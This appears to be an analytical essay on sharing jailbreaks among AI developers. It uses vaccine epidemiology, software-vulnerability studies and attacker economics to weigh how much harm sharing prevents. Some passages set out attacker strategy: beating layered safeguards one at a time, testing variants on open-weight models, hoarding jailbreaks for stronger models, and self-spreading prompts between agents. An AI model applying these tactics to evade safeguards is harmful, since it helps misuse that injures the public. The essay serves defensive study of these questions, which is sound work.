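In the worked example, raising effectiveness from 90% to 100% would increase the net reduction only from 36% to 40%. Cutting the share replaced from 50% to 25%, with effectiveness still at 90%, would increase the net reduction to 54%. Developers can measure effectiveness in their own tests, but not replacement.

The formula counts attacks, not harm. If a replacement does only a fraction h of the harm of the attack it replaces, the last term becomes (1 − share replaced × h). If every blocked attack is replaced by one that is half as harmful, harm falls by 36%, the same as if half of the blocked attackers had given up. Similarly, English children carried as much pneumococcus as before, but mostly of less invasive kinds. Attackers who fall back on a clumsier technique or a weaker model may also achieve less, but their replacement attacks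 won't necessarily be less harmful.

### Influenza, where sharing never ends

Influenza changes too quickly for any vaccine to last. Laboratories in well over a hundred countries share samples and data through a World Health Organization (WHO) network, and twice a year WHO's experts use them to choose strains for the next vaccine. WHO's *Recommendations for influenza vaccine composition for the 2026-2027 northern hemisphere season* (2026) notes that regulators and drug companies around the world follow this advice. Two of the three strains in WHO's February 2026 list differ from those in its September 2025 list.

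The virus can still change after the experts have chosen the vaccine strains. A variant called subclade K, which dominated the northern winter of 2025–26, had drifted a long way from the strain in the vaccine. *Early influenza virus characterisation and vaccine effectiveness in England in autumn 2025* reported that antibodies against the vaccine strains reacted poorly to subclade K in the laboratory. Yet the vaccine was 72–75% effective at keeping children and teenagers out of hospital with influenza, and 32–39% effective in adults. *Influenza vaccine effectiveness from nine studies during drifted A(H3N2) subclade K predominance* (Lucaccioni and colleagues, 2026) estimated 25–45% effectiveness for all ages in Europe and described this as similar to other seasons. In Beijing the figure was 23.5%, according to *Modest protection from vaccination against influenza A(H3N2) subclade K, Beijing,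 China*. Over a longer period, estimates from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention have ranged more widely, from 10% for 2004–05 to 60% for 2010–11.

Influenza is probably a better guide than smallpox to what sharing jailbreaks could achieve. The laboratories that track influenza have not eliminated it and do not expect to. They help maintain partial protection, which would decay if they stopped and is often useful even when the vaccine is a poor match for the circulating strains. A jailbreak exchange would likewise be a permanent expense, to be judged by how much misuse it prevents each year.

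Both defences and attacks can change faster for jailbreaks than for influenza. Influenza vaccines take about six months to make after WHO recommends the strains, whereas Anthropic trained and released its new classifier for Claude Fable 5 in under three weeks. But an attacker can reword a prompt in minutes. Influenza would also keep changing if nobody were vaccinated, because people acquire immunity from infection. An attacker has no reason to change a prompt that works, so how often prompts change depends on how often developers block them.

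### Why vaccines outlast drugs

Replacement brings in strains that a vaccine never covered, but a covered strain can also change until the vaccine no longer works on it, which is called vaccine escape. Pathogens escape drugs far more often than they escape vaccines. Six years after doctors began using penicillin, most *Staphylococcus aureus* samples from British hospitals were resistant to it, whereas most human vaccines have kept working for decades. Kennedy and Read (2017), in *Why does drug resistance readily evolve but vaccine resistance does not?*, attribute this to vaccines acting earlier and attacking more targets at once.

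A patient usually takes a drug after falling ill. By then the body contains a huge number of bacteria or viruses, and a few may already have a mutation that lets them survive it. A vaccinated person's immune system attacks soon after the bacteria or viruses arrive, when there are few of them and they vary little. It also tends to clear the infection before the person can pass it on, so a slightly resistant mutant gets few chances to spread.

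This advantage carries over to jailbreaks only in part. By the time a developer discovers a jailbreak in use, attackers know the technique and may have made dozens of variants. Sharing the jailbreak gives other developers a chance to act before anyone has tried it on their models, so for them the fix is closer to a vaccine than a treatment. But while a virus cannot reproduce outside a host, an attacker can develop variants on a downloaded open-weight model, where no developer is watching, and then try the best ones on a commercial model. Limiting attempts and closing suspicious accounts early would restore some of the advantage, because fewer variants would reach the defended model.

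The number of targets matters because a pathogen has to evade all of them together. Kennedy and Read mention that a tetanus booster can produce about 100 different antibodies in one person and a different set in another. A single mutation that defeats one of these antibodies is very unlikely to defeat them all. Vaccines that have failed often lacked this variety. The hepatitis B vaccine relies almost entirely on one site of nine amino acids, and several single mutations let the virus escape. Newer whooping cough vaccines contain only a few of the bacterium's proteins, and bacteria that do not make one of them, pertactin, have become more common in several countries.

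AI developers can copy this by using several safeguards at once. Suppose three safeguards each independently miss 5% of variants. A random variant gets past all three with probability 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 1 in 8,000, so an attacker who sees only a refusal needs 8,000 tries on average. But if the service reveals which safeguard blocked the request, the attacker may be able to defeat them one at a time, keeping each solution while working on the next. That takes about 20 tries per safeguard, or 60 in all.

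The safeguards may also fail together. Kennedy and Read describe how *Yersinia ruckeri*, a bacterium that infects farmed fish, escaped a vaccine with many targets through single mutations that each removed several targets. Similarly, a jailbreak that makes a request look innocent could get past both refusal training and an input classifier. Three safeguards trained on the same examples of harmful requests are unlikely to be as independent as the calculation assumes.

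Most fixes for jailbreaks today are probably closer to drugs than to vaccines, both in their timing and in how many targets they have. Sharing jailbreaks early would help with the timing, but each developer would still have to build defenses with multiple targets.

### A vaccine that kept lethal strains in circulation

Some vaccines protect the recipient without stopping transmission, and the vaccine for Marek's disease, a viral infection of chickens, may have made the disease worse for unvaccinated birds. Until the 1950s it mostly caused mild paralysis, but today's worst strains kill up to 100% of unvaccinated birds. A virus that kills so fast would normally die out, because dead birds stop shedding it. However, farmers have vaccinated against Marek's disease since 1970, and vaccinated birds survive infection and keep shedding the virus.

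Read, Baigent and colleagues (2015), in *Imperfect Vaccination Can Enhance the Transmission of Highly Virulent Pathogens*, tested how vaccination affects the spread of lethal strains. They infected ten chickens with one of the two deadliest strains and housed them with ten healthy, unvaccinated birds. When the infected chickens were unvaccinated, they all died within ten days, and none of their companions caught the virus. When the infected chickens had been vaccinated, they lived for 30 days or more, and all their companions caught the virus and died. In a separate experiment with five strains, vaccination reduced the total amount of virus shed by chickens with the mildest strain but raised it by several orders of magnitude for the deadliest.

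Read and colleagues say that these results do not prove that vaccination caused the lethal strains to evolve. Poultry farming changed in many other ways, and broilers now live half as long, which would also favour faster-killing strains. They claim that vaccination is enough to keep such strains circulating. Bull and Antia (2022), in *Which ‘imperfect vaccines’ encourage the evolution of higher virulence?*, argue that vaccines favour higher virulence only under narrow conditions, and that no human vaccine has led to a major increase in virulence, with whooping cough as a possible minor exception. Vaccination can also protect unvaccinated birds. The review *Livestock disease resilience* describes later experiments in which unvaccinated birds were less likely to fall ill if they caught the virus from vaccinated birds than from other unvaccinated ones.

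An equivalent among attackers would require three conditions. The most harmful techniques would have to be short-lived today, for instance because a serious incident leads to an investigation and a rapid fix. More powerful techniques would also have to attract more users, much as the deadlier strains of a virus may spread faster while their hosts live. Finally, safeguards would have to prevent the incidents without stopping the technique. For example, a developer's filter might remove the worst answers while the jailbreak still works for everything else. Nobody would investigate, because no disaster had occurred, and the technique would stay in use until someone took it to a model without the filter.

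That is conjecture for human attackers, but self-copying prompts come closer to it. In the AgentWorm experiments, restricting an agent's commands prevented the harmful action but barely slowed the spread, and an owner has little reason to clean up an agent that seems to be working normally. Developers could reduce the risk by sharing the jailbreaks their filters caught as well as those that did damage.

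### Whether flaws run out

Replacement would eventually stop if attackers ran out of techniques. Whether they can run out depends partly on the attack surface, a term from software security. In a 2011 paper, Pratyusa Manadhata and Jeannette Wing defined a system's attack surface as the ways in which an adversary can enter it and potentially cause damage. They measured it by listing the functions, communication channels and stored data that an attacker could use, and weighing the damage each could do against the effort of using it. The measure doesn't count flaws in the code, so a program with many flaws but few ways in can have a small attack surface.

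A chatbot's attack surface includes typed text, images, uploaded files and the web pages it reads, and it grows whenever the developer adds a feature. An attacker who does not mind which model gives the harmful answer can also try every other sufficiently capable model. Blocking one jailbreak on all of them removes one route, and how much that matters depends on how many routes remain. Software researchers have argued about a similar question for two decades.

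In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla examined whether finding and fixing flaws made programs noticeably safer. The data could not rule out that people keep finding flaws in a given program at a constant rate for years. If so, the program has so many flaws that fixing one barely reduces the number left.

In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter (2006) reached a more hopeful answer by following the OpenBSD operating system through fifteen versions over seven and a half years. They separated old code from new because new code brings new flaws. In the latest version, 61% of the code was older than the study and had not changed since. Reports of flaws from that early period became less frequent, with strong statistical support, but the decline was slow. Ozment had earlier estimated a faster decline in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability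 Hunting*, and later added a note that the larger data set showed depletion starting later and going more slowly. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox’s Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD record to 22 years and added nine years of the Firefox browser. Both became safer with age, although newer developers did not necessarily write safer code.

The evidence now favours Ozment and Schechter's view that the number of flaws in a fixed body of code falls over years. But developers usually replace AI models every few months, and each new model is largely new code for this purpose. A jailbreak fix can also leave the underlying weakness in place, whereas a software patch usually removes the flaw. The parts that could improve with age are those that developers carry from one model to the next, such as classifiers and collections of past jailbreaks. A shared collection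 would let each developer test a new model against all the jailbreaks that had worked on any developer's older models.

### How often two people find the same flaw

Rescorla's argument also depended on how often attackers rediscover flaws that researchers have found. In a 2004 mailing-list exchange, Rescorla pointed out that if a well-meaning researcher finds a flaw and tells nobody, it causes no intrusions until an attacker finds it independently or somebody discloses it. If attackers rarely rediscover such flaws, fixing them prevents few attacks.

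Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND, an American research institute, later used data from 2002 to 2016 to measure rediscovery in a collection of zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's maker. According to CyberScoop, they found that other people had discovered only 0.87% of a given stock after 90 days, 5.7% after a year and 40% after 14 years. The average zero-day lasted 6.9 years before someone found, published and patched it. AI models that search the same code in similar ways may well duplicate one another's finds more often than people did.

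The argument also applies to jailbreaks that hired testers discover. If no attacker would have found one of these, sharing it achieves little and creates another chance of a leak. The argument does not apply to jailbreaks that developers detect in real misuse, because attackers already have them. An exchange should therefore prioritize those.

Overlap between finders can also be used to estimate how many jailbreaks are left. Ecologists estimate fish populations by marking a catch, releasing it and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Suppose two teams working separately each find 50 techniques. If 25 are on both lists, the total is probably around 100 (50 × 50 ÷ 25). If only one is on both lists, the estimate rises to 2,500. The method underestimates the total when some techniques are much easier to find than others, since both teams will find the easy ones. Developers would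 need to pool their reports to make this estimate.

### Many prompts, fewer techniques

The number of jailbreaks that remain after one is blocked depends heavily on what counts as a separate jailbreak. Language models read text in fragments called tokens, and a typical model has a vocabulary of about 100,000, which allows 10^100 different 20-token prompts. Nearly all would be gibberish, but any one jailbreak still has far too many sensible rewordings to list, so attackers will never run out of new wordings.

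There may be far fewer techniques than jailbreaks, if new jailbreaks are mostly old ideas in new combinations. To test this, *Adversarial Déjà Vu* (Dabas et al., 2025) extracted the methods from 32 jailbreak papers published over two years and reduced them to a smaller dictionary of basic skills. Combinations of a few skills from earlier papers could account for much of what later attacks did, and the fit improved as the dictionary grew. A safeguard trained on the skills might therefore recognise combinations it had never seen. This could greatly reduce the number of attacks it needs to be trained on, since 67 building blocks are enough to make over 10^8 variants.

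Different techniques may also work for the same reason. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, studied how various types of jailbreak alter a model's internal activity. They found that a correction derived from one type could weaken types that looked quite different, and that successful jailbreaks tended to make the model register a request as less harmful. This looks like cross-protection, which would make each shared example more valuable.

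There are reasons to be more pessimistic. *Steering Beyond the Support* notes that real jailbreaks keep evolving and often differ from those in the training set, and it proposes a defence that needs no examples of jailbreaks. A dictionary built from research papers may also miss whatever attackers have kept secret. Even a small number of building blocks can be hard to ban, because fiction, translation and role-play are ordinary uses of a chatbot and users would not tolerate a classifier that always blocked them.

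Developers can avoid part of this problem by screening for the harmful answer instead of the technique. Some vaccine designers similarly target parts of a virus that it cannot easily change. An attacker who wants instructions for making a nerve agent needs an answer that contains them, whatever prompt is used. Attackers can still disguise the output, and Kennedy and Read warn that viruses have evolved resistance even to antibodies aimed at their stable parts. But a classifier that screens answers does not have to keep up with every new technique, and shared examples would mainly reveal disguises.

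### Monoculture and shared blind spots

Diversity among hosts matters as well as diversity among attacks. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer et al., 2003) warned that most of the world's computers ran Microsoft software, so they were vulnerable to the same viruses at the same time. It called this a monoculture, after fields planted with one crop that a single blight can destroy.

Within days of the report's release, rtk (2003), a contributor to a security mailing list, replied that all code has mistakes and that attackers go for the largest target. On that view, spreading users across more systems just moves the attacks around. *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (Birman and Schneider, 2009) made a more developed case, arguing that a monoculture is a sensible defence if each copy is automatically varied, so that an attack built for one copy fails on the next. Microsoft had already begun doing this.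 It announced in March 2006 that Windows Vista would scramble code to resist viruses and worms, according to CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006). Geer felt vindicated but thought the underlying risk had not changed.

For jailbreaks, the value of diversity depends on whether the attacker can choose the model. Suppose there are four models, and a new technique has a 10% chance of working on each. If the models share the same weaknesses, the technique has a 10% chance of working on all four and otherwise works on none. If their weaknesses are independent, it has only a 0.01% chance of working on all four but a 34% chance of working on at least one. An attacker willing to use any of the four is therefore better off when the models differ, while an attacker who needs one particular model has a 10% chance either way. Diversity helps most against attacks that have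 to succeed in many places at once, such as a self-copying prompt moving between companies' agents.

Sharing jailbreaks could make models' weaknesses more alike. If every developer trains its safeguards on the same collection, those safeguards may all stop the jailbreaks in it and miss the same ones outside it. An attacker who found one gap could then exploit it in every developer's models. Influenza vaccines already carry this risk, because manufacturers around the world follow WHO's strain recommendations. When subclade K drifted away from the recommended strain, every company's vaccine became a poorer match for it.

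The size of this effect for AI is uncertain. Models that represent text in similar ways already tend to be vulnerable to the same jailbreaks, so the shared collection would add to an existing similarity. The collection would also remove many weaknesses, which may outweigh the harm of a few shared ones. In the four-model example, suppose sharing reduced the chance of success against each model from 10% to 5% but made the models' weaknesses identical. An attacker who could choose among the models would succeed 5% of the time instead of 34%, but the chance of all four failing together would rise from 0.01% to 5%.

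Kennedy and Read's work on drug resistance suggests how to keep some of the diversity. When doctors give different drugs to different patients, a mutation that defeats one drug helps the pathogen only in patients taking that drug, so resistance spreads more slowly. AI developers could similarly share examples of jailbreaks but not the classifiers they build from them. One company might train its model to refuse, another might screen the answers and a third might look for patterns across an account's requests. A variant that got past one of these safeguards would be less likely to get past the others. Developers could also keep some of the shared examples out of training and use them to test whether each safeguard recognises the technique or only the examples it was trained on.

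## A model of different attackers facing the same shared defence

When several developers fix a shared jailbreak, all the attackers who used it face the same obstacle, but they don't all react in the same way. To estimate how much harm the fix prevents, one has to count the stopped attempts separately for each type of attacker.

### What differs between attackers

Attackers differ in skill, persistence, budget, access to other models and the harm they would do if they succeeded. Skill determines the chance, p, that any one try gets past the new safeguard. Persistence determines the number of tries, n, and a bigger budget buys more of them. Access to other models gives the attacker some chance, m, of succeeding elsewhere after failing here. If the tries are independent, the fix stops the attacker with probability

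(1 − p)^n × (1 − m)

Persistence alone can greatly affect how often a fix stops an attacker. If three equally skilled attackers each have a 5% chance of success per try and no other model to turn to, the fix stops the one who tries once 95% of the time, the one who tries 18 times 40% of the time, and the one who tries 58 times only 5% of the time. A developer that closed accounts after ten tries would stop both persistent attackers about 60% of the time, unless they could get more accounts. Six accounts would be enough for 58 tries.

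*System Reliability and Free Riding*, by the economist Varian, arrives at a similar split by comparing how hard effort is for each side with what that side has at stake. The attacker and the defender each choose how much effort to make, and the outcome depends on the difference between their efforts. If effort is easier for the defender, relative to the stakes, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to keep it that way. If it is easier for the attacker, the defender has to make as much effort as it can and the attacker keeps attacking anyway. Most people who copy prompts probably belong in the first situation and state teams in the second.

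Differences between people can make herd immunity easier to reach, as in the COVID-19 model by Britton and colleagues. Differences between attackers may instead weaken a shared defence, because the attackers who are hardest to stop may also be the most dangerous. Attackers who want something badly enough can also spend time or money to become harder to stop, whereas a patient's susceptibility is mostly a matter of luck.

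More skilled attackers are plausibly more dangerous in general, but not in every case. A team that can defeat good safeguards may need the model's help less than an amateur does, and only the harm that the help adds should count. Someone with money but no skill can also buy a working jailbreak, which makes them about as hard to stop as the seller.

### Three groups of attackers

The numbers in the following example are invented for illustration. It has three types of attacker: copyists, who use prompts they find; adapters, who can alter a prompt that has stopped working; and expert teams, who develop their own jailbreaks. An "attempt" is a whole project, however many prompts it takes, that would have succeeded if developers did not share jailbreaks with each other.

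| Group | Share of attempts | Harm per attempt | Share of harm | Stopped by sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyists | 90% | 1 | 12% | 95% |
| Adapters | 9% | 20 | 23% | 40% |
| Expert teams | 1% | 500 | 65% | 5% |

Out of every 100 attempts, sharing stops 85.5 by copyists, 3.6 by adapters and 0.05 by expert teams, or about 89% in total. Without sharing, the 100 attempts would do 770 units of harm (90 from copyists, 180 from adapters and 500 from expert teams). Sharing prevents 182.5 of those units (85.5 + 72 + 25), so expected harm falls by only 24%.

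If half of the blocked adapters succeed on another model, harm falls by 19%. Attempts still fall by 87%, compared with 89% without this displacement, so a developer that counted only attempts could easily overlook it.

The remaining misuse is also more serious on average. Harm per successful attempt rises from 7.7 units to 54, and expert teams' share of successes rises from one in a hundred to about one in eleven. With roughly a ninth as many successful attempts to examine, a developer's investigators could spend much longer on each and might catch an expert team they would otherwise have missed. The 24% figure doesn't include this benefit.

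It would be very hard to confirm any of this from incident records. If there were 1,000 attempts a year, ten would come from expert teams, and sharing would stop one expert attempt every two years.

### When sharing prevents most of the harm

The fall in harm is an average of the three blocking rates (95%, 40% and 5%), weighted by each group's share of the harm. It therefore depends heavily on how much harm an expert team would do, which is also the number people are least likely to know. The table varies this number and keeps the rest of the example fixed.

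| Harm per expert attempt | Fall in harm | Fall if half of blocked adapters succeed elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 55% | 42% |
| 50 | 50% | 39% |
| 500 | 24% | 19% |
| 5,000 | 8% | 7% |

Sharing prevents most of the harm only if an expert's attempt does less than 50 times as much damage as a copyist's. If every attempt did equal harm, sharing would reduce harm by the full 89%. Attempts may do roughly equal harm when the attackers want scam messages, because the damage depends mainly on volume. This is much less likely for biological weapons, where a single success could do more harm than everything else combined.

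The most harmful attackers may not be experts, though. If adapters could do as much harm as expert teams (500 units each), sharing would prevent 38% of the harm, or 20% if half of the blocked adapters succeeded elsewhere. The benefit would then depend heavily on whether other developers also had the fix.

In the original example, a better fix for copyists barely reduces harm further. If their blocking rate rises from 95% to 100%, harm falls by 24.3% instead of 23.7%. If the rate for expert teams rises from 5% to 20%, harm falls by 33%, about the same as if the rate for adapters doubles. If the groups instead differ only in persistence, as in the calculation with 1, 18 and 58 tries, a limit of ten tries that nobody could evade would reduce harm by 64%. Expert teams would try to evade the limit, but sharing information about linked accounts might do more against them than sharing prompts.

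### Attackers who save their jailbreaks

The three-group example assumes every attempt happens now. But an expert team can also keep a jailbreak secret until a more capable AI model comes out. The July 2026 blog post *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* gives a small model of that choice.

A saved jailbreak may stop working because the developer improves its classifiers, because somebody else reports it, or because it fails on the next model. If its half-life is h months, the chance that it still works after Δ months is 2^(−Δ/h). Meanwhile, AI models improve. Suppose their capability doubles every τ months, and each doubling adds one unit to what the attacker can gain. A jailbreak worth $100 today would be worth $200 after one doubling and $300 after two, if it still worked. The expected value of waiting Δ months, relative to using the jailbreak now, is

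U(Δ) = 2^(−Δ/h) × (1 + Δ/τ)

Waiting another month increases the value of a working jailbreak by a proportion of about 1/(τ + Δ) and reduces its chance of working by about (ln 2)/h. The attacker should stop waiting when these are equal, so the best wait is

Δ* = max(0, h/ln 2 − τ)

The post sets τ to 4.3 months. The post gives this as the doubling time for the length of tasks that AI models can complete, as measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The table applies the formula to four half-lives.

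| Half-life | Best wait | Chance it still works | Value if it works | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | None | 100% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 6 months | 4 months | 60% | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 12 months | 13 months | 47% | 4.0 | 1.9 |
| 24 months | 30 months | 42% | 8.1 | 3.4 |

Attackers do best to use a jailbreak immediately if its half-life is less than about three months. When half-lives are longer, strategic attackers hold back their best jailbreaks, so developers who judge their safeguards by the attacks they see will overestimate how well those safeguards work.

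The post does not apply the model to sharing between developers, so what follows is an inference. If sharing shortened the half-life from twelve months to three, attackers would have no reason to wait, and the expected value of each jailbreak to them would fall from 1.9 to 1. But they would use more of their jailbreaks. Out of 100 with a half-life of twelve months, they would use 47, because the other 53 would stop working first. With a half-life of three months, they would use all 100 at once, against weaker models. If harm is proportional to the attackers' gains, it would fall by nearly half while incidents more than doubled, so judging the exchange by its incident count would make it look like a failure.

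### Whether sharing would really shorten the wait

If an attacker keeps a jailbreak completely secret, sharing between developers shortens its half-life only when somebody else discovers it or when safeguards built from other shared examples also block it. Sharing has a much more direct effect on a jailbreak that an attacker has used, because once one developer detects it, all of them can fix it.

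*Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) treats these two effects separately in an earlier model of when to use a secret software flaw. In that model, persistence is the chance that an unused flaw survives another year (a different sense from an attacker's persistence), and stealth is the chance that a flaw survives being used. The attacker does not know how much will be at stake in future years, so the best policy is to use the flaw only when the stakes reach a threshold. This threshold is lower when persistence is low, because the flaw may not last, and higher when stealth is low, because using the flaw is likely to destroy it.

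In one example, the stakes each year are equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 6, and the attacker values next year's gains at 90% of this year's. With persistence at 80% and stealth at 70%, it is best to use the flaw every year. If stealth falls to 10%, it is best to wait for stakes of at least 3. By the same formula, if persistence also fell to 50%, it would be best to wait for stakes of at least 2. It would be best to use the flaw every year again only if persistence were below about 39%.

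Sharing could therefore make expert teams more patient if it reduced stealth a lot and persistence only a little. This seems more likely for a jailbreak unlike anything in the shared collection. Such a jailbreak would still be worth less to its owner, whose best expected return in the example falls from 9.5 to 4.3 when stealth falls to 10%. But developers would see less of it in ordinary years and might first encounter it in a crisis.

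Layered safeguards offer a more reliable way to shorten the half-life. Axelrod and Iliev point out that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant, relied on four secret flaws. Fixing any one of them would have weakened the worm, so its makers were under pressure to act early. Similarly, if a jailbreak has to get past three safeguards, and its ability to beat each has an independent half-life of 12 months, the jailbreak as a whole has a half-life of four months. The best wait then falls from 13 months to about six weeks.

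The best wait also depends on the assumption that value rises by one unit with each doubling of capability. If value doubled each time, the formula would give no finite best wait at a half-life of twelve months, and the attacker would keep waiting. If value stopped growing after the first doubling, the best wait would be 4.3 months. The post acknowledges that growth could be faster or slower than it assumes. A fraudster who only needs fluent messages probably gained most of the benefit some time ago, whereas a group that wants help with a difficult weapon may gain almost nothing until models are capable enough.

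Many attackers are also not strategic in this way. Axelrod and Iliev note that for criminals who steal card details, the stakes are much the same every year, so they do best to use a flaw as soon and for as long as possible. The July 2026 model counts only one use of a jailbreak, so it leaves out the income a criminal would lose by waiting. It also leaves out the risk that the attacker will not be around to benefit. A gang with an even chance of breaking up within a year should treat a half-life of twelve months as six, which cuts the wait from 13 months to four.

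Governments do not always wait when they should. In 2010 China stopped exporting rare-earth minerals during a dispute with Japan over a detained fishing captain. Japan released the captain within three days, but importing countries then invested in other suppliers. Axelrod and Iliev consider the export halt a mistake, because China could have kept the threat in reserve for years.

The model also requires developers to respond to attacks. If a developer never fixes a jailbreak, attackers can keep using it and have no reason to save it. The July 2026 post says that new models are sometimes vulnerable to very common jailbreaks, but that safeguards at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are improving. Stockpiling therefore makes most sense against the developers that respond fastest, which are probably also the most willing to share jailbreaks.

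### Who pays to find jailbreaks

The discussion so far has assumed that the shared defence exists, but each developer has to decide whether to contribute to it. Economists treat this as a problem of public goods, which benefit even people who have not contributed to them. In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, Hirshleifer (1983) distinguished public goods by how individual contributions combine. Only the largest contribution counts under a best-shot rule, and only the smallest counts under a weakest-link rule.

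Finding a jailbreak is close to a best-shot problem, because once one developer has found and shared it, a second discovery adds little. In Varian's model, the party that gains most from protection relative to its costs makes all the effort in such cases, and everyone else free rides. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested the theory with human subjects and found the most free riding under the best-shot rule and the least under the weakest-link rule.

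In *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003) modelled two firms that exchange information about attacks and defences. Each spends less on security than it would alone, because it gets some benefit from the other's spending. Security can still improve, since each firm gets more protection for the same money, but it can also get worse, depending on how well the other firm's work substitutes for one's own. Without some extra incentive, each firm also does better by withholding its own information while using the other's.

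Shared jailbreaks are likely to be a good substitute for a developer's own research against the prompts that copyists use, but a poor one against the jailbreaks of expert teams, which may take original research to anticipate. If developers who joined an exchange cut back on that research, they could lose more than they gained. In the three-group example, a 38% rise in harm from the remaining expert attempts would cancel the whole benefit of sharing.

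### Who has a reason to install the fix

When an attacker can use any of several models, installing the fix is a weakest-link problem, because one unpatched model is enough, as in the earlier example of four models. Varian found that in this case the party with the least to gain relative to its costs sets the level of protection for everyone. When costs vary, adding parties weakens protection, because the highest cost among them tends to rise.

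Suppose that x units of effort give protection of 1 − e^(−x) and that each unit costs 1. Acting alone, a developer that valued complete protection at 20 would choose 95%, and one that valued it at 2 would choose 50%. If only the weaker protection counts, both settle at 50%, because extra effort by the first developer achieves nothing. The best level for the two together is 91%. Moving there would make the first developer 6.5 units better off and the second 0.9 worse off, so the first could pay for the second's extra effort and still be better off.

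That calculation requires each developer to be harmed when attackers succeed on another developer's model. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) studies this kind of dependence among airlines that transfer luggage to one another. An airline can screen the bags it checks in, but a bomb may still arrive in a bag from another airline. In the paper's two-airline example, which uses deliberately large risks, screening costs 185. If the other airline screens, an airline's expected cost is 185 with screening and 200 without. If the other airline does not screen, the expected cost is 285 with screening and 280 without. Each airline therefore does best to copy the other, and both can get stuck not screening, at an expected cost of 280 each instead of 185.

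In such a situation, persuading one airline is enough to bring in the other. With many parties, it may take a group. *Modeling interdependent risks* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2007) works out the smallest coalition that would tip everyone else into protecting themselves. Kunreuther and Heal also suggest that an industry association could require screening and let its members refuse bags from airlines that do not comply. The nearest equivalent in AI is a self-copying prompt that passes between agents running on different companies' models. An ordinary jailbreak of one company's model might also harm other developers if it caused a disaster that led to strict rules for all of them.

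Ordinary jailbreaks resemble burglary. Kunreuther and Heal observe that a visible alarm sends the burglar to another house, so each new alarm increases the risk for the neighbours without one. Suppose a burglar will rob one of four identical houses and take 1,000, and an alarm costs 300. Each household's expected loss is 250, so nobody buys an alarm. If an insurer forces one household to buy one, the expected loss for the other three rises to 333 each, and a second household buys one too. The expected loss for each household still without an alarm then rises to 500 and finally to 1,000, so all four end up with alarms. Together they have spent 1,200 to prevent a loss of 1,000. This is a bad bargain for the households, but similar spending might be worthwhile in AI, where most of the harm falls on the public.

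*Secure or Insure?* (Grossklags, Christin and Chuang, 2008) analyses a harsher version in which an attacker always succeeds against the least protected player and leaves the rest alone. Each player then wants slightly more protection than the weakest player, so no fixed set of choices is stable, and for nearly all costs and risks the players together spend more than is best for the group. A developer in this position has good reason to install fixes but equally good reason not to share them, since helping a competitor could leave it as the easiest target.

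### The contrast with vaccination

Parents deciding whether to vaccinate a child face the opposite incentive, because other people's vaccinations make the child less likely to catch the disease. Bauch and Earn (2004), in *Vaccination and the theory of games*, point out that once enough people are immune, even a tiny risk from the vaccine outweighs the risk of infection. Self-interest alone may therefore prevent a country from eradicating a disease.

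Bauch, Galvani and Earn (2003), in *Group interest versus self-interest in smallpox vaccination policy*, estimated the shortfall. People in their model could be vaccinated at once, with a one-in-a-million risk of dying from the vaccine, or wait to see whether terrorists released smallpox, which had a 1% chance. Vaccinating 47% of people in advance would have minimised expected deaths. If people acted in their own interest, only 19% would choose vaccination in advance, and expected deaths would be 54% higher. Across 100,000 runs with other plausible values, the best level of advance vaccination averaged 65% and the self-interested level 48%, with 22% more deaths on average.

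In polls at the time, about 60% of Americans said they would have the vaccine, more than the model predicted. Bauch and colleagues suggest that people may have overestimated the chance of an attack, since the model also gives 60% if that chance is set at 4.7%. Developers can misjudge their risks too, so it would be unwise to rely on any of these games to forecast exactly who will install a fix.

The games are more useful for comparing incentives. A developer cannot free ride on its competitors' fixes the way a parent can on other people's vaccinations, so it has less reason to do nothing, as long as misuse harms the developer itself. If all the harm falls on strangers, a developer may decide against a new classifier to avoid its false alarms, much as a parent may decide against a vaccine to avoid its side effects.

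Liability could change that preference. Varian found that in weakest-link cases, making parties pay for whatever damage follows is not enough. A court should instead set a standard of care and hold liable only those who fall below it. Proving which developer's model helped an attacker may be difficult, but the records of a sharing exchange would at least show when each developer received a jailbreak, and a court could then ask how long each took to install a fix.

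## Experiments on transfer between models and on learning from shared examples

A developer gains from a shared jailbreak only if the jailbreak would have worked on its own model and the developer can learn to block more than that exact prompt. Laboratory experiments have tested both conditions. The defences worked well against attackers who reused a known technique but poorly against attackers who studied the defence.

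### Which jailbreaks carry over

In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested transfer on 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. They applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests to make 10,329 prompts, and collected ten answers to each prompt from every model, about two million in total. Another AI model scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how much it helped with the harmful request.

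They collected ten answers to each prompt because a model may refuse a prompt once and comply the next time. For nearly one prompt in five, the lowest of the ten scores was 0 and the highest was 1. A developer that tries a shared jailbreak once and closes the report after a refusal could therefore be badly wrong about whether the jailbreak works on its model.

To measure how alike two models are, Angell and colleagues gave both the same 10,000 harmless prompts. A language model turns each prompt into a long series of numbers, and prompts that it treats as related get similar numbers. For each prompt, they listed the 100 other prompts with the most similar numbers in each model, then compared the two lists. The similarity score is the number of prompts on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If the lists share 50 prompts, the score is 50/150, or 0.33.

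They then checked, for all 380 ordered pairs of models, whether a jailbreak's average score on the first model predicted its success on the second. It did for every pair of very similar models, but the prediction was good for some dissimilar pairs and poor for others. The link between similarity and transfer was stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters, which is mildly worrying because commercial models are probably even larger.

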